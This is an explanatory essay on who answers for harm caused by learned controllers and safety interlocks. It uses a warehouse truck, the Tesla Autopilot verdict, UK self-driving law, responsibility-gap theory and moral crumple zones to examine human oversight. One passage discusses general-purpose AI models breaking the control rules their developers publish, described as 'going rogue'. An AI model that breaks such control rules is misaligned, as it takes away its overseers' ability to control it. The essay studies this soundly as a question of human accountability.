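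In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award against Tesla included compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation covered a third of the total losses of about $129 million, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. If the European directive had applied and a court had found the car defective, the victims could have claimed all the compensation from Tesla.

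The split would have mattered even more if McGee had been the one injured. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing. A manufacturer could therefore owe a bystander a large sum but owe an injured driver nothing for the same design.

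Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged the court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August, and there has been no sign of a ruling since.

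The appeal could affect other manufacturers. If the court accepts the Chamber's argument, the truck's integrator could point out that competitors' trucks do not measure their own braking either. If the court upholds the verdict, a warning in the manual will protect a company less if its software could have enforced it. Courts have given little other guidance so far. Fortune (2025) reported that lawsuits against Tesla over crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, and the company's settlements of other Autopilot cases in 2026 left similar questions undecided.

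### One answerable company in the United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids much of this argument by requiring one company to answer for how a self-driving car behaves. Before the government authorises such a car, a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, must become its "authorised self-driving entity". Regulators can then fine that company, require changes or withdraw the authorisation without first deciding whether the learned controller or the interlock was at fault. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false information, can be a crime.

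While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives, but must take over when the car properly requests it. This immunity covers only authorised self-driving features, so a safety driver testing a prototype, like the one prosecutors charged in Tempe, would not have it. If no one on board can take over, a licensed operator also has duties.

Crash victims claim compensation separately, under a 2018 law that makes the car's insurer pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. Both laws apply to vehicles on roads and in other public places, so neither would normally cover a truck inside a warehouse.

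## Is a learned controller like a human operator?

Britain's rules for self-driving cars treat the software a little like a driver, but hold a company responsible for how it drives. The comparison is natural because a learned controller often does a job that a person used to do, and courts have long experience of judging how carefully people do such jobs.

Suppose the warehouse company buys the truck to replace a forklift driver. Neither the driver nor the network can see behind the racks, so both act on incomplete information. Both learned from experience, and both passed tests that covered only some of the situations they would meet. Both work within limits somebody else set, such as a site speed limit or a braking threshold. Nobody can directly inspect the skill of either one. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), points out that people use examinations and psychological tests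 because they cannot look into one another's heads, and engineers have to test neural networks for the same reason.

### The "computer driver"

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, propose that legislatures write this comparison into law by creating a legal category called the "computer driver". A crash victim could then bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer for the way its software drove. The category is a legal fiction, so nobody has to believe that the software is a person.

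Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* would have a court compare the software's driving with the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, stresses that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one, since an average would include people who drive drunk.

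*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical car whose manufacturer tells owners to take a nap. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the police arrest the sleeping owner. A human driver who did the same would normally be negligent, because breaking a traffic law without an excuse counts as negligence. Under the paper's proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible for the death.

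The proposal covers public roads, but the same test works for the warehouse truck. An attentive forklift driver would notice a freshly mopped aisle and slow down. The truck did not, so it drove negligently. The court would judge the network and the interlock together by how the truck moved, so the injured worker would not need to show whether the network, the braking formula or the manual was at fault.

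This simplicity is the proposal's main advantage. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability for unusual cases and use negligence for everyday crashes, because negligence claims are quicker and cheaper. Courts could also keep using the existing rules for dividing fault. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, but this division becomes unclear when equipment does the driving. Calling the software a driver would leave the states in charge of liability rules.

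The standard also prevents a manufacturer from using its software's overall safety record to excuse a particular crash. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients can still be negligent with the next one, and Koopman and Widen want the same to be true of software that halves the death rate.

### Objections to the proposal

A court can compare the truck's log with the classic English definition of negligence without deciding whether the truck has a mind. That definition, from a case of 1856, is about conduct, and covers failing to do what a reasonable person would do or doing what a prudent person would not. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on logic programming for self-driving vehicles, quotes it, but also notes that lawyers use "negligence" for carelessness or inattention, which only a human mind can have. The objection that software cannot be careless applies only to this second sense.

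A standard based on fault can also miss danger. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet of robotaxis that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis keep braking for no visible reason. The driver behind is legally to blame every time, so the computer driver is never negligent even though there are more crashes. An oversensitive interlock could cause the same pattern in a warehouse where people drive forklifts behind the truck. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety statistics to count every crash, whoever was at fault.

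People also disagree about which human driver to use for the comparison. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts two answers in its discussion of a 2026 robotaxi crash in Santa Monica, during a chaotic school drop-off. Waymo compares its software with a driver who is always attentive and never tired, which emphasizes reaction time. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver, who might already have been going more slowly. Either comparison could be too lenient where machines can do better than people. For example, a truck that reacted as slowly as an attentive person might meet the standard even if a cheap software change would make it react faster.

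American states are taking different approaches to liability for autonomous vehicles. Two Missouri bills would create special rules for both product defects and negligent operation. The think tank Reason Foundation told state senators in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that such rules were premature and unnecessary for safety. Utah's legislature passed *S.B. 292*, which limits the kinds of claim people can bring against some makers of automated driving systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that there is no comprehensive federal statute, so victims depend on a patchwork of state law and ordinary negligence and product claims.

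### Where the comparison breaks down

The threat of losing a licence or a job makes some forklift drivers more careful, but no threat affects a network. Legal penalties can improve its driving only if they fall on people who can change its training or the design around it. Koopman gives this as the reason for making the manufacturer responsible. In California, police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Aii, an American think tank, comments that the police are still policing human decisions, even if the person who made them is further removed from the violation.

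A network also cannot testify about its decisions as a human operator can. After the Key Largo crash, George McGee could tell the court that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that rates part of a video frame 83% likely to show a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, it rates the same object 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. Nobody can ask the detector what changed. A language model could generate an explanation, but someone would still have to show that the explanation matched the detector's calculation.

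However, a network is easier to examine than a witness in one respect, because engineers can replay the sensor data from an accident, shift the worker's position in the data by half a metre and see whether the truck would have braked. They can do this only if the integrator has recorded the data and the developer has kept the exact version of the network that was running, so both companies have a duty to preserve evidence that a human driver would remember.

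A learned controller has no sense of duty, so it won't report problems unless it was designed to. A forklift driver who feels the brakes weakening will probably tell the mechanic, and one who finds a wet floor may warn the next shift, even though these tasks may not be in any job description. When the company replaces the driver with a self-driving truck, these tasks go undone unless somebody assigns them to another person or adds a sensor. In the worn-brake accident, a human driver might have noticed the problem weeks before anyone was hurt.

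Unlike one driver's bad habit, a bad software update affects every truck that installs it. Koopman and Widen warn that such an update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the manufacturer could withdraw it. Shared software also makes some harm easier to foresee. If one truck takes a corner too fast because of its training, the manufacturer has reason to expect the same from every truck with that training, whereas a manager who sees one forklift driver do it learns little about the other drivers. The manufacturer may not be to blame for the first injury, but a second one a month later would be much harder to excuse.

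A person whose vehicle keeps braking by itself may take this as a warning and drive differently. A network changes its behaviour only if its training penalises interventions, and some networks come to depend on the interlock. People can ignore warnings too, but McGee could understand the Autopilot warnings he ignored, so he deserves some blame. With the truck, whoever receives the intervention log and can retrain the network has the duty to respond.

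### Matthias's responsibility gap

These differences are all reasons to hold people responsible rather than the controller. But Matthias argues that sometimes no person can fairly be held responsible. In his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts. Control means being able to choose freely among alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. The manual describes how the machine will behave, and the operator who follows it takes over control from the manufacturer. Matthias gives the example of a candle. If its owner burns the house down while using it normally, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

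A machine that learns fits neither case. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover made its choice using data it collected on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control over the rover to take the blame.

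The size of the responsibility gap depends on how the machine learns. A programmer who writes every line can explain each one, so any error is the programmer's. Nobody can read what a trained network has stored, but engineers can at least test it before release. If the machine keeps learning after release, those tests go out of date, and its designer has to accept that it will make errors as it improves. A truck whose network changes only with a monthly update therefore leaves a smaller gap than twelve trucks that learn from one another overnight.

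Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

### Three gaps with the same causes

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Burton and colleagues (engineers, a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher) separate the two and add a problem that arises earlier, during design.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from the truck |
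|---|---|---|
| Semantic gap | A complete specification of what the designers want | The designers want the truck to hit nobody, but their formula covers only people who stand still |
| Responsibility gap | Enough control and knowledge for anyone to deserve blame | A retrained network behaves dangerously in a way that careful testing did not reveal |
| Liability gap | Someone from whom the victim can claim compensation | The truck cannot commit a legal wrong, so its user is not liable in the way an employer would be |

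They trace all three to the same causes: unpredictable surroundings, a complicated system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

Because of the liability gap, a company can save money by replacing its workers with a more dangerous machine. Suppose the warehouse's forklift drivers negligently injure one visitor every four years, and each claim costs £60,000. As their employer, the company pays an average of £15,000 a year. If it replaces them with trucks that injure one visitor every two years, it may owe nothing, as long as it chose and maintained the trucks with reasonable care. An injured visitor would have to sue the manufacturer, and Burton and colleagues explain why that was difficult under English law. Software might not count as a product, and a manufacturer could argue that a learned fault arose after sale. The European Union's new directive largely removes both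 obstacles, but it does not apply in England.

Burton and colleagues would treat the machine as an employee, but only to make its user liable for what it does. Widen and Koopman compare the machine to a driver and would make its manufacturer liable. The choice affects who has a reason to be careful. A manufacturer that pays for injuries can raise its prices, so the warehouse company would bear some of the cost either way. But if the manufacturer is liable, a site that mops its aisles in the middle of a shift might pay the same price as one that waits until the trucks have stopped, which would give it less reason to wait.

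### Replies to the responsibility gap

Some philosophers deny there is a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that harm from a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. The truck's developer cannot predict a particular collision, but can know that a new network triggers the interlock forty times a day instead of twice. Releasing it anyway is a choice the developer controls and understands.

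Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He says that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors, so it does not settle who is responsible when one occurs. That is too strict a test for responsibility. A company that sends out vans with bad brakes does not know which van will crash, but few people would excuse it for that reason. The reply is weaker when the developer has tested thoroughly and reduced the risk as far as anyone could reasonably expect. Some collisions will still happen, even though the developer may have been right to release the network.

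An organisation could also accept responsibility in advance. The integrator might promise to compensate anyone the truck injures and to explain every accident publicly, whatever the cause. Such a promise can make the integrator liable and accountable, but it cannot make the integrator guilty, because blaming someone for an accident implies that they did something wrong, and agreeing to take the blame does not make that true. Matthias's question about blame therefore remains open.

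The question of who is responsible may not always need an answer. In Matthias's example, a technician steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. Ryan and colleagues cite the philosopher Munch's argument that a responsibility gap can even be welcome, because it spares people unfair blame and relieves them of difficult decisions. They reply that leaving responsibility unclear exposes people to unfair blame, usually the nearest operator, and makes it harder to learn from accidents. These points can both be right. Blaming nobody is better than blaming the wrong person, but investigators can establish that nobody is to blame only by finding out what each person knew and could have done.

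### Does an interlock narrow the gap?

The engineer who writes the braking rule is in a position that Matthias considers straightforward, because the engineer can read, explain and change every line and so has both control and foresight. If the formula assumes a dry floor, and everyone knows that warehouses have wet ones, there is no responsibility gap. If an accident breaks a rule that the interlock enforces, then one of the interlock's assumptions was false, and for most of those assumptions somebody could have known that.

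The rule gives this control only over the hazards it covers. It does not apply to a pallet that slides off and hits someone. But falling loads are a familiar danger, and whoever had the job of listing the hazards may be at fault for leaving them out. An interlock therefore narrows the gap in responsibility, and does not just move it to unlisted hazards. The remaining gap covers harm that careful people would not have listed and false assumptions that nobody could reasonably have discovered.

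Burton and colleagues suggest a way to shrink this remainder. A team of engineers, experienced users and lawyers would discuss difficult cases, compare their judgements with their principles and with what is technically possible, and revise each until they fit together. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The team might discuss whether the truck should brake hard for one person if a tall load could then fall on another. After that, they could not claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover what happens after the design is finished, such as a change in how the warehouse uses the truck.

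Other philosophers would stop talking about responsibility gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes splitting it into one problem about knowledge and another about control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, focus on "control gaps", the difference between the control an agent has and the control it morally ought to have. On this view, the integrator should fit a good interlock because it makes the truck safer, whether or not it makes blame easier to assign.

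### When people say a machine "went rogue"

The way people describe an accident can also make a gap look wider than it is. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, discusses the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose developers publish rules for keeping them under control. When a model breaks one of these rules, people say it "went rogue". Singhal objects that people wrote the rule and that breaking it reveals a situation they did not foresee, so calling the model rogue blames the machine for a failure of human foresight.

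Singhal borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction to slow down that keeps working after the engineer has gone home. The truck's braking rule is the same kind of instruction. If the warehouse company writes in its accident report that the truck "ignored" a worker on the wet floor, readers will look for a fault in the truck. If the company writes instead that the braking formula used a figure for a dry floor, they will ask who chose that figure and who knew about the mopping.

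The argument goes too far if it implies that every such event is somebody's fault. Singhal accepts that training can produce behaviour that nobody involved expected, and would hold each person accountable only according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Those are close to Matthias's conditions, so better wording cannot close a real responsibility gap. It is also useful to record what the network did, because a command to drive at somebody is evidence that the network needs retraining, but it is a mistake to end the report there.

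## Is an interlock like a supervisor?

If the truck's network does the job of a forklift driver, its interlock seems to do the job of the driver's supervisor. It continuously checks the network's commands and overrides them when necessary. A human supervisor can be answerable for an accident somebody else causes, so the comparison might suggest that the interlock is answerable for what the network does.

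Like a supervisor, an interlock has authority over the work. But it lacks the other things that make a supervisor answerable: knowledge of the work, discretion to depart from a rule, and a duty to notice when the rule no longer fits.

### Authority without discretion

An interlock has more authority than a human supervisor in one respect. A forklift driver can ignore a supervisor who shouts "stop", but an interlock blocks the network's command before it reaches the motors. But it can only block commands, while a supervisor can also close an aisle, send a driver for retraining or take a forklift out of service.

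The interlock's process model contains only a speed, a distance and an assumed braking strength. A supervisor who sees a cleaner with a mop can work out that the trucks will need more room to stop, even if nobody mentioned wet floors in training. The interlock's inputs do not change when the cleaner arrives.

Discretion matters when following the rule would do harm. In the ramp accident, the truck rolled back and trapped a worker's leg against a parked trolley. A supervisor would tell a driver to ease the truck forward. If the interlock's formula measures distance in every direction, it will block that command, because the worker is too close for the truck to move at all. The law gives human agents some room for such decisions. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) cites an Israeli statute that lets an agent go beyond their instructions to take urgent and unforeseen action that protects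 the interests of the person they act for.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility. Industrial plants therefore rely on their operators to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to that paper, calls the variability of human performance "an indispensable asset". But a supervisor with a late delivery to load may also use that discretion to wave a truck through an aisle that should be closed. An interlock would keep the aisle closed however late the delivery was, which is one reason for installing one.

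The duty to notice is the hardest to transfer to a machine. An interlock cannot report that its assumptions are false unless an engineer adds a way to check them. A brake sensor would let the truck report weak brakes, but it would not reveal that the truck's detector misses crouching people, and the sensor could fail too. Bainbridge described the same problem with automatic alarms, which are needed because people cannot monitor a plant closely enough, but which leave somebody having to notice when the alarm stops working.

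An interlock relies entirely on judgements people made earlier. Like the speed bump in Latour's example, it keeps applying an engineer's instruction when the engineer is no longer there. The engineer is responsible for whether the instruction was sensible, but someone on site has to notice when it goes out of date. For the truck, that person has to know both the braking figure and the mopping rota.

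### Employers' liability without an employee's fault

An employer can be liable for an accident at work in two ways. Under vicarious liability, it is liable for a wrong that an employee commits while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. Under negligent supervision, it is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising someone. Open Casebook, a site of free law textbooks, gives the example of an employer who knowingly hires a pizza driver who drives blindfolded.

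These rules are hard to apply to software. According to Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a claimant must first prove that the employee was negligent, so replacing employees with machines can create the liability gap that Burton and colleagues describe. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also requires an agent to consent to act for someone else. Several legal scholars would extend the rules to close the gap. In *Tort Law and AI* (2024), Lim and Morgan argue that the law should be "tech-impartial", so that victims do not lose rights when a machine takes over a job.

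Lior would treat the machine as an agent and make its "principal" strictly liable. The principal is whoever is best able to monitor, supervise and guide the machine. In one of Lior's examples, a security robot runs over an infant in a shopping mall car park. The mall chose the route and could monitor the robot remotely, so it is the principal. If the robot's designer knew about the malfunction and did not update the software, the designer is a principal too, and the two are jointly liable. In the wet-floor accident, the warehouse company chose when to mop and the integrator could have changed the threshold, so both would probably be principals.

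Lior admits that the analogy is imperfect. Courts ask whether a human employee's accident happened in the course of employment, but a truck has no life outside work, so its principal would answer for everything it does. The principal's liability is also not really vicarious, because the truck has no liability to pass on, and this can affect insurance coverage. Lior considers strict liability more important than a perfect fit. A more practical problem is that Lior would identify the principal separately for each accident, so the warehouse company and the integrator would not know in advance which of them needed to take precautions.

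Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, offers a test that companies could apply in advance. A company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and substantially benefits from it, and is then liable as it would be for a human employee. The warehouse company clearly benefits from the truck. Its control is doubtful, because it chooses the aisles but cannot alter the network or the braking rule. The integrator can alter both, but its benefit may be limited to the price of the truck.

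A court would still need a way to decide when an algorithm is negligent. Diamantis, in *Reasonable AI*, proposes comparing its injury rate with the combined rate for all the people and machines that do the same work. If forklifts and driverless trucks together injure one person every 100,000 hours, and one model of driverless truck injures one every 80,000, that model is negligent under this test. The test suits large fleets, but it would excuse a truck with a good overall record even when it slid into someone on a wet floor, whereas Koopman and Widen's comparison with a careful human driver would not. Diamantis does not present the problem as solved. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for a good model of vicarious liability for algorithms and finds that most available models fail them.

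In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) avoid asking whether the machine was at fault by looking only at what people did. They would hold those who design and use AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and would not let anyone reduce their duty by replacing a person with a machine. Under this approach, a company can be negligent in using a badly trained or badly controlled program, much as it can be negligent in supervising a worker.

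The warehouse company might reply that it supervised the trucks by buying an interlock with a valid certificate. This is a good answer unless the company had reason to doubt the interlock, for example because managers knew that cleaners mopped the aisles during shifts or that staff left trucks in maintenance mode. Ayres and Balkin apply their argument mainly to language models that defame people or infringe copyright, so they do not say how closely a company must watch a machine that already has an interlock.

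All these proposals make people or organisations liable, usually those that use or control the machine, without treating the interlock as a party. But where liability still depends on an employee's fault, an injured person has a reason to look for a human employee to accuse. In the warehouse, the obvious candidate is the overseer who watches twelve trucks on a screen.

### The person watching the screen

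Bainbridge observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The rest is often the most difficult part of the job, and automation removes the practice that would make someone good at it. In the plants Bainbridge described, operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing. An overseer who must take over suddenly, probably because something unusual has gone wrong, has no such preparation.

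Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If each truck's interlock has to act twice a day, the twelve interlocks together fail only about once every 14 months, so the truck's overseer would almost never see a failure. If a truck failed to brake 1.8 metres from a worker, it would reach them in 0.9 seconds.

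People also stop checking machines that usually work, and sometimes trust machines that have malfunctioned. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, but every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Htin also describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

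None of these people was watching warehouse trucks, and much of the evidence is old. But more recently, Cockburn (2026) writes in *Accountability Is A Design Property* that the main difficulties of effective oversight have not changed significantly since programmable control systems arrived in the 1970s.

As one exception, Bainbridge mentions that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. If each truck made 40 demands a day, the overseer could see 480 interventions and learn a lot about what causes them. With a safer network, the overseer would lose most of that experience. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

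### How an interlock can hide trouble

Although the overseer cannot react to a missed demand in time, they could notice over several weeks that a truck was becoming less safe. An interlock can make this harder. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control.

Suppose a truck is moving at two metres per second and its interlock triggers when a person standing still is 1.8 metres away. As the brakes wear, the truck stops closer and closer to the person.

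| Speed the brakes remove each second | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.0 metres per second | The truck stops 20 centimetres short |
| 1.8 metres per second | The truck stops 9 centimetres short |
| 1.7 metres per second | The truck stops 2 centimetres short |
| 1.6 metres per second | The truck hits the person at 0.4 metres per second |

If the overseer's screen shows only collisions, the truck's record will look perfect until its brakes reach the condition in the last row. The integrator could instead display every intervention, with the distance left after each stop. The overseer would then see the gap shrinking and could withdraw the truck before it hit anyone. The same display would also show that a retrained network had raised the fleet's demands on the interlock from 24 a day to 480.

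An alarm for every intervention would be a mistake. At 480 interventions a day, one would sound every minute of an eight-hour shift, and Bainbridge cautions that too many flashing lights confuse operators. Bainbridge also reports a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A weekly chart for each truck, with an alarm only when the gap fell below ten centimetres, would demand less attention. Bainbridge's argument supports such a display, but it is not experimental evidence that overseers would act on one.

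People can also come to rely on an interlock that stops working when conditions become difficult. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people on board. In normal flight, the Airbus A330's computers rejected any command that would make it stall, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply to keep the aircraft up. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the aircraft switched to a mode without this protection. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they steer.

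One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. At an extreme angle, the computer classed the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

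French investigators found several causes, including the frozen sensors, the aircraft's feedback to the crew, the pilots' training and the crew's responses. According to Elish, American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish calls a person in the pilots' position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having had limited control. Certification can contribute to this. By Elish's account, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

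Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. By the time the overdoses became public, nearly two years after the first, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

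While Elish is concerned with public blame, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in English law. If an AI system recommends a treatment, a doctor accepts it and the patient is harmed, a claim against the software company is expensive and hard to prove, so the doctor is easier to sue. The hospital may pay, but it is vicariously liable only if the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor absorbs liability as a heat sink absorbs heat, despite having had little influence over the recommendation.

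Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, which supports doctors, has warned that they could face allegations of negligence for rejecting good advice from software as well as for following bad advice. *Accidental injustice*, an article on the law in England and Wales, urges lawmakers to consider pooling the risk.

The truck's overseer usually has less time to think than the doctor, but the injured worker's lawyer could still argue that the overseer should have pressed the stop button.

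### When is it fair to hold the overseer responsible?

There is still a good case for keeping a named person responsible. Elish considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. Somebody also has to deal with situations the rules do not cover, such as the trapped leg on the ramp. A clearly defined role can also protect the person who holds it. Ryan and colleagues argue that defining everyone's safety tasks early helps people show, after an accident, that they did theirs carefully.

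Liability can also give people a reason to check what a machine is doing, but this works less well if they trust it too much. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) includes this overconfidence in an economic model where the manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI system and the user chooses how much effort to put into their own judgement. An overconfident user sees little risk in relying on the system, so the threat of damages may not make them much more careful. The manufacturer also has less reason to improve the system if the user will pay for its mistakes.

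Under Cockburn's test, oversight is meaningful if the person could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". That requires time, information, authority and training. The overseer's present job doesn't provide enough of any of these, but the warehouse company and the integrator could change the job.

| Condition | The overseer's job now | A job the overseer could fairly answer for |
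|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a second to react to a missed demand | A working day to respond to a worrying trend |
| Information | The trucks' positions on a screen | The number of interventions and the distance left after each stop |
| Authority | A stop button | The power to withdraw a truck without a manager's approval |
| Training | How to use the screen | Regular practice with worn brakes, wet floors and missed detections |

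Even a diligent operator cannot respond to a failure without enough time. Bainbridge held that failures lasting only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Operators also need training, and Htin would treat a company as negligent if it taught them to use an AI system but not to handle its failures.

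Redesigning the machine can also make responsibility fairer. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a medical system could predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one. The doctor would then make a real decision and could more comfortably accept liability for it.

An overseer with the redesigned job might see that a truck was stopping two centimetres from people and leave it running. If the truck hit someone the next day, the overseer would deserve blame. The Tempe safety driver is a harder case. The driver had enough time and authority to brake, but was doing a solitary monitoring job of a kind that people do badly. If the warehouse company keeps the overseer's job as it is now, the managers who designed the job are more to blame for a missed stop than the overseer.
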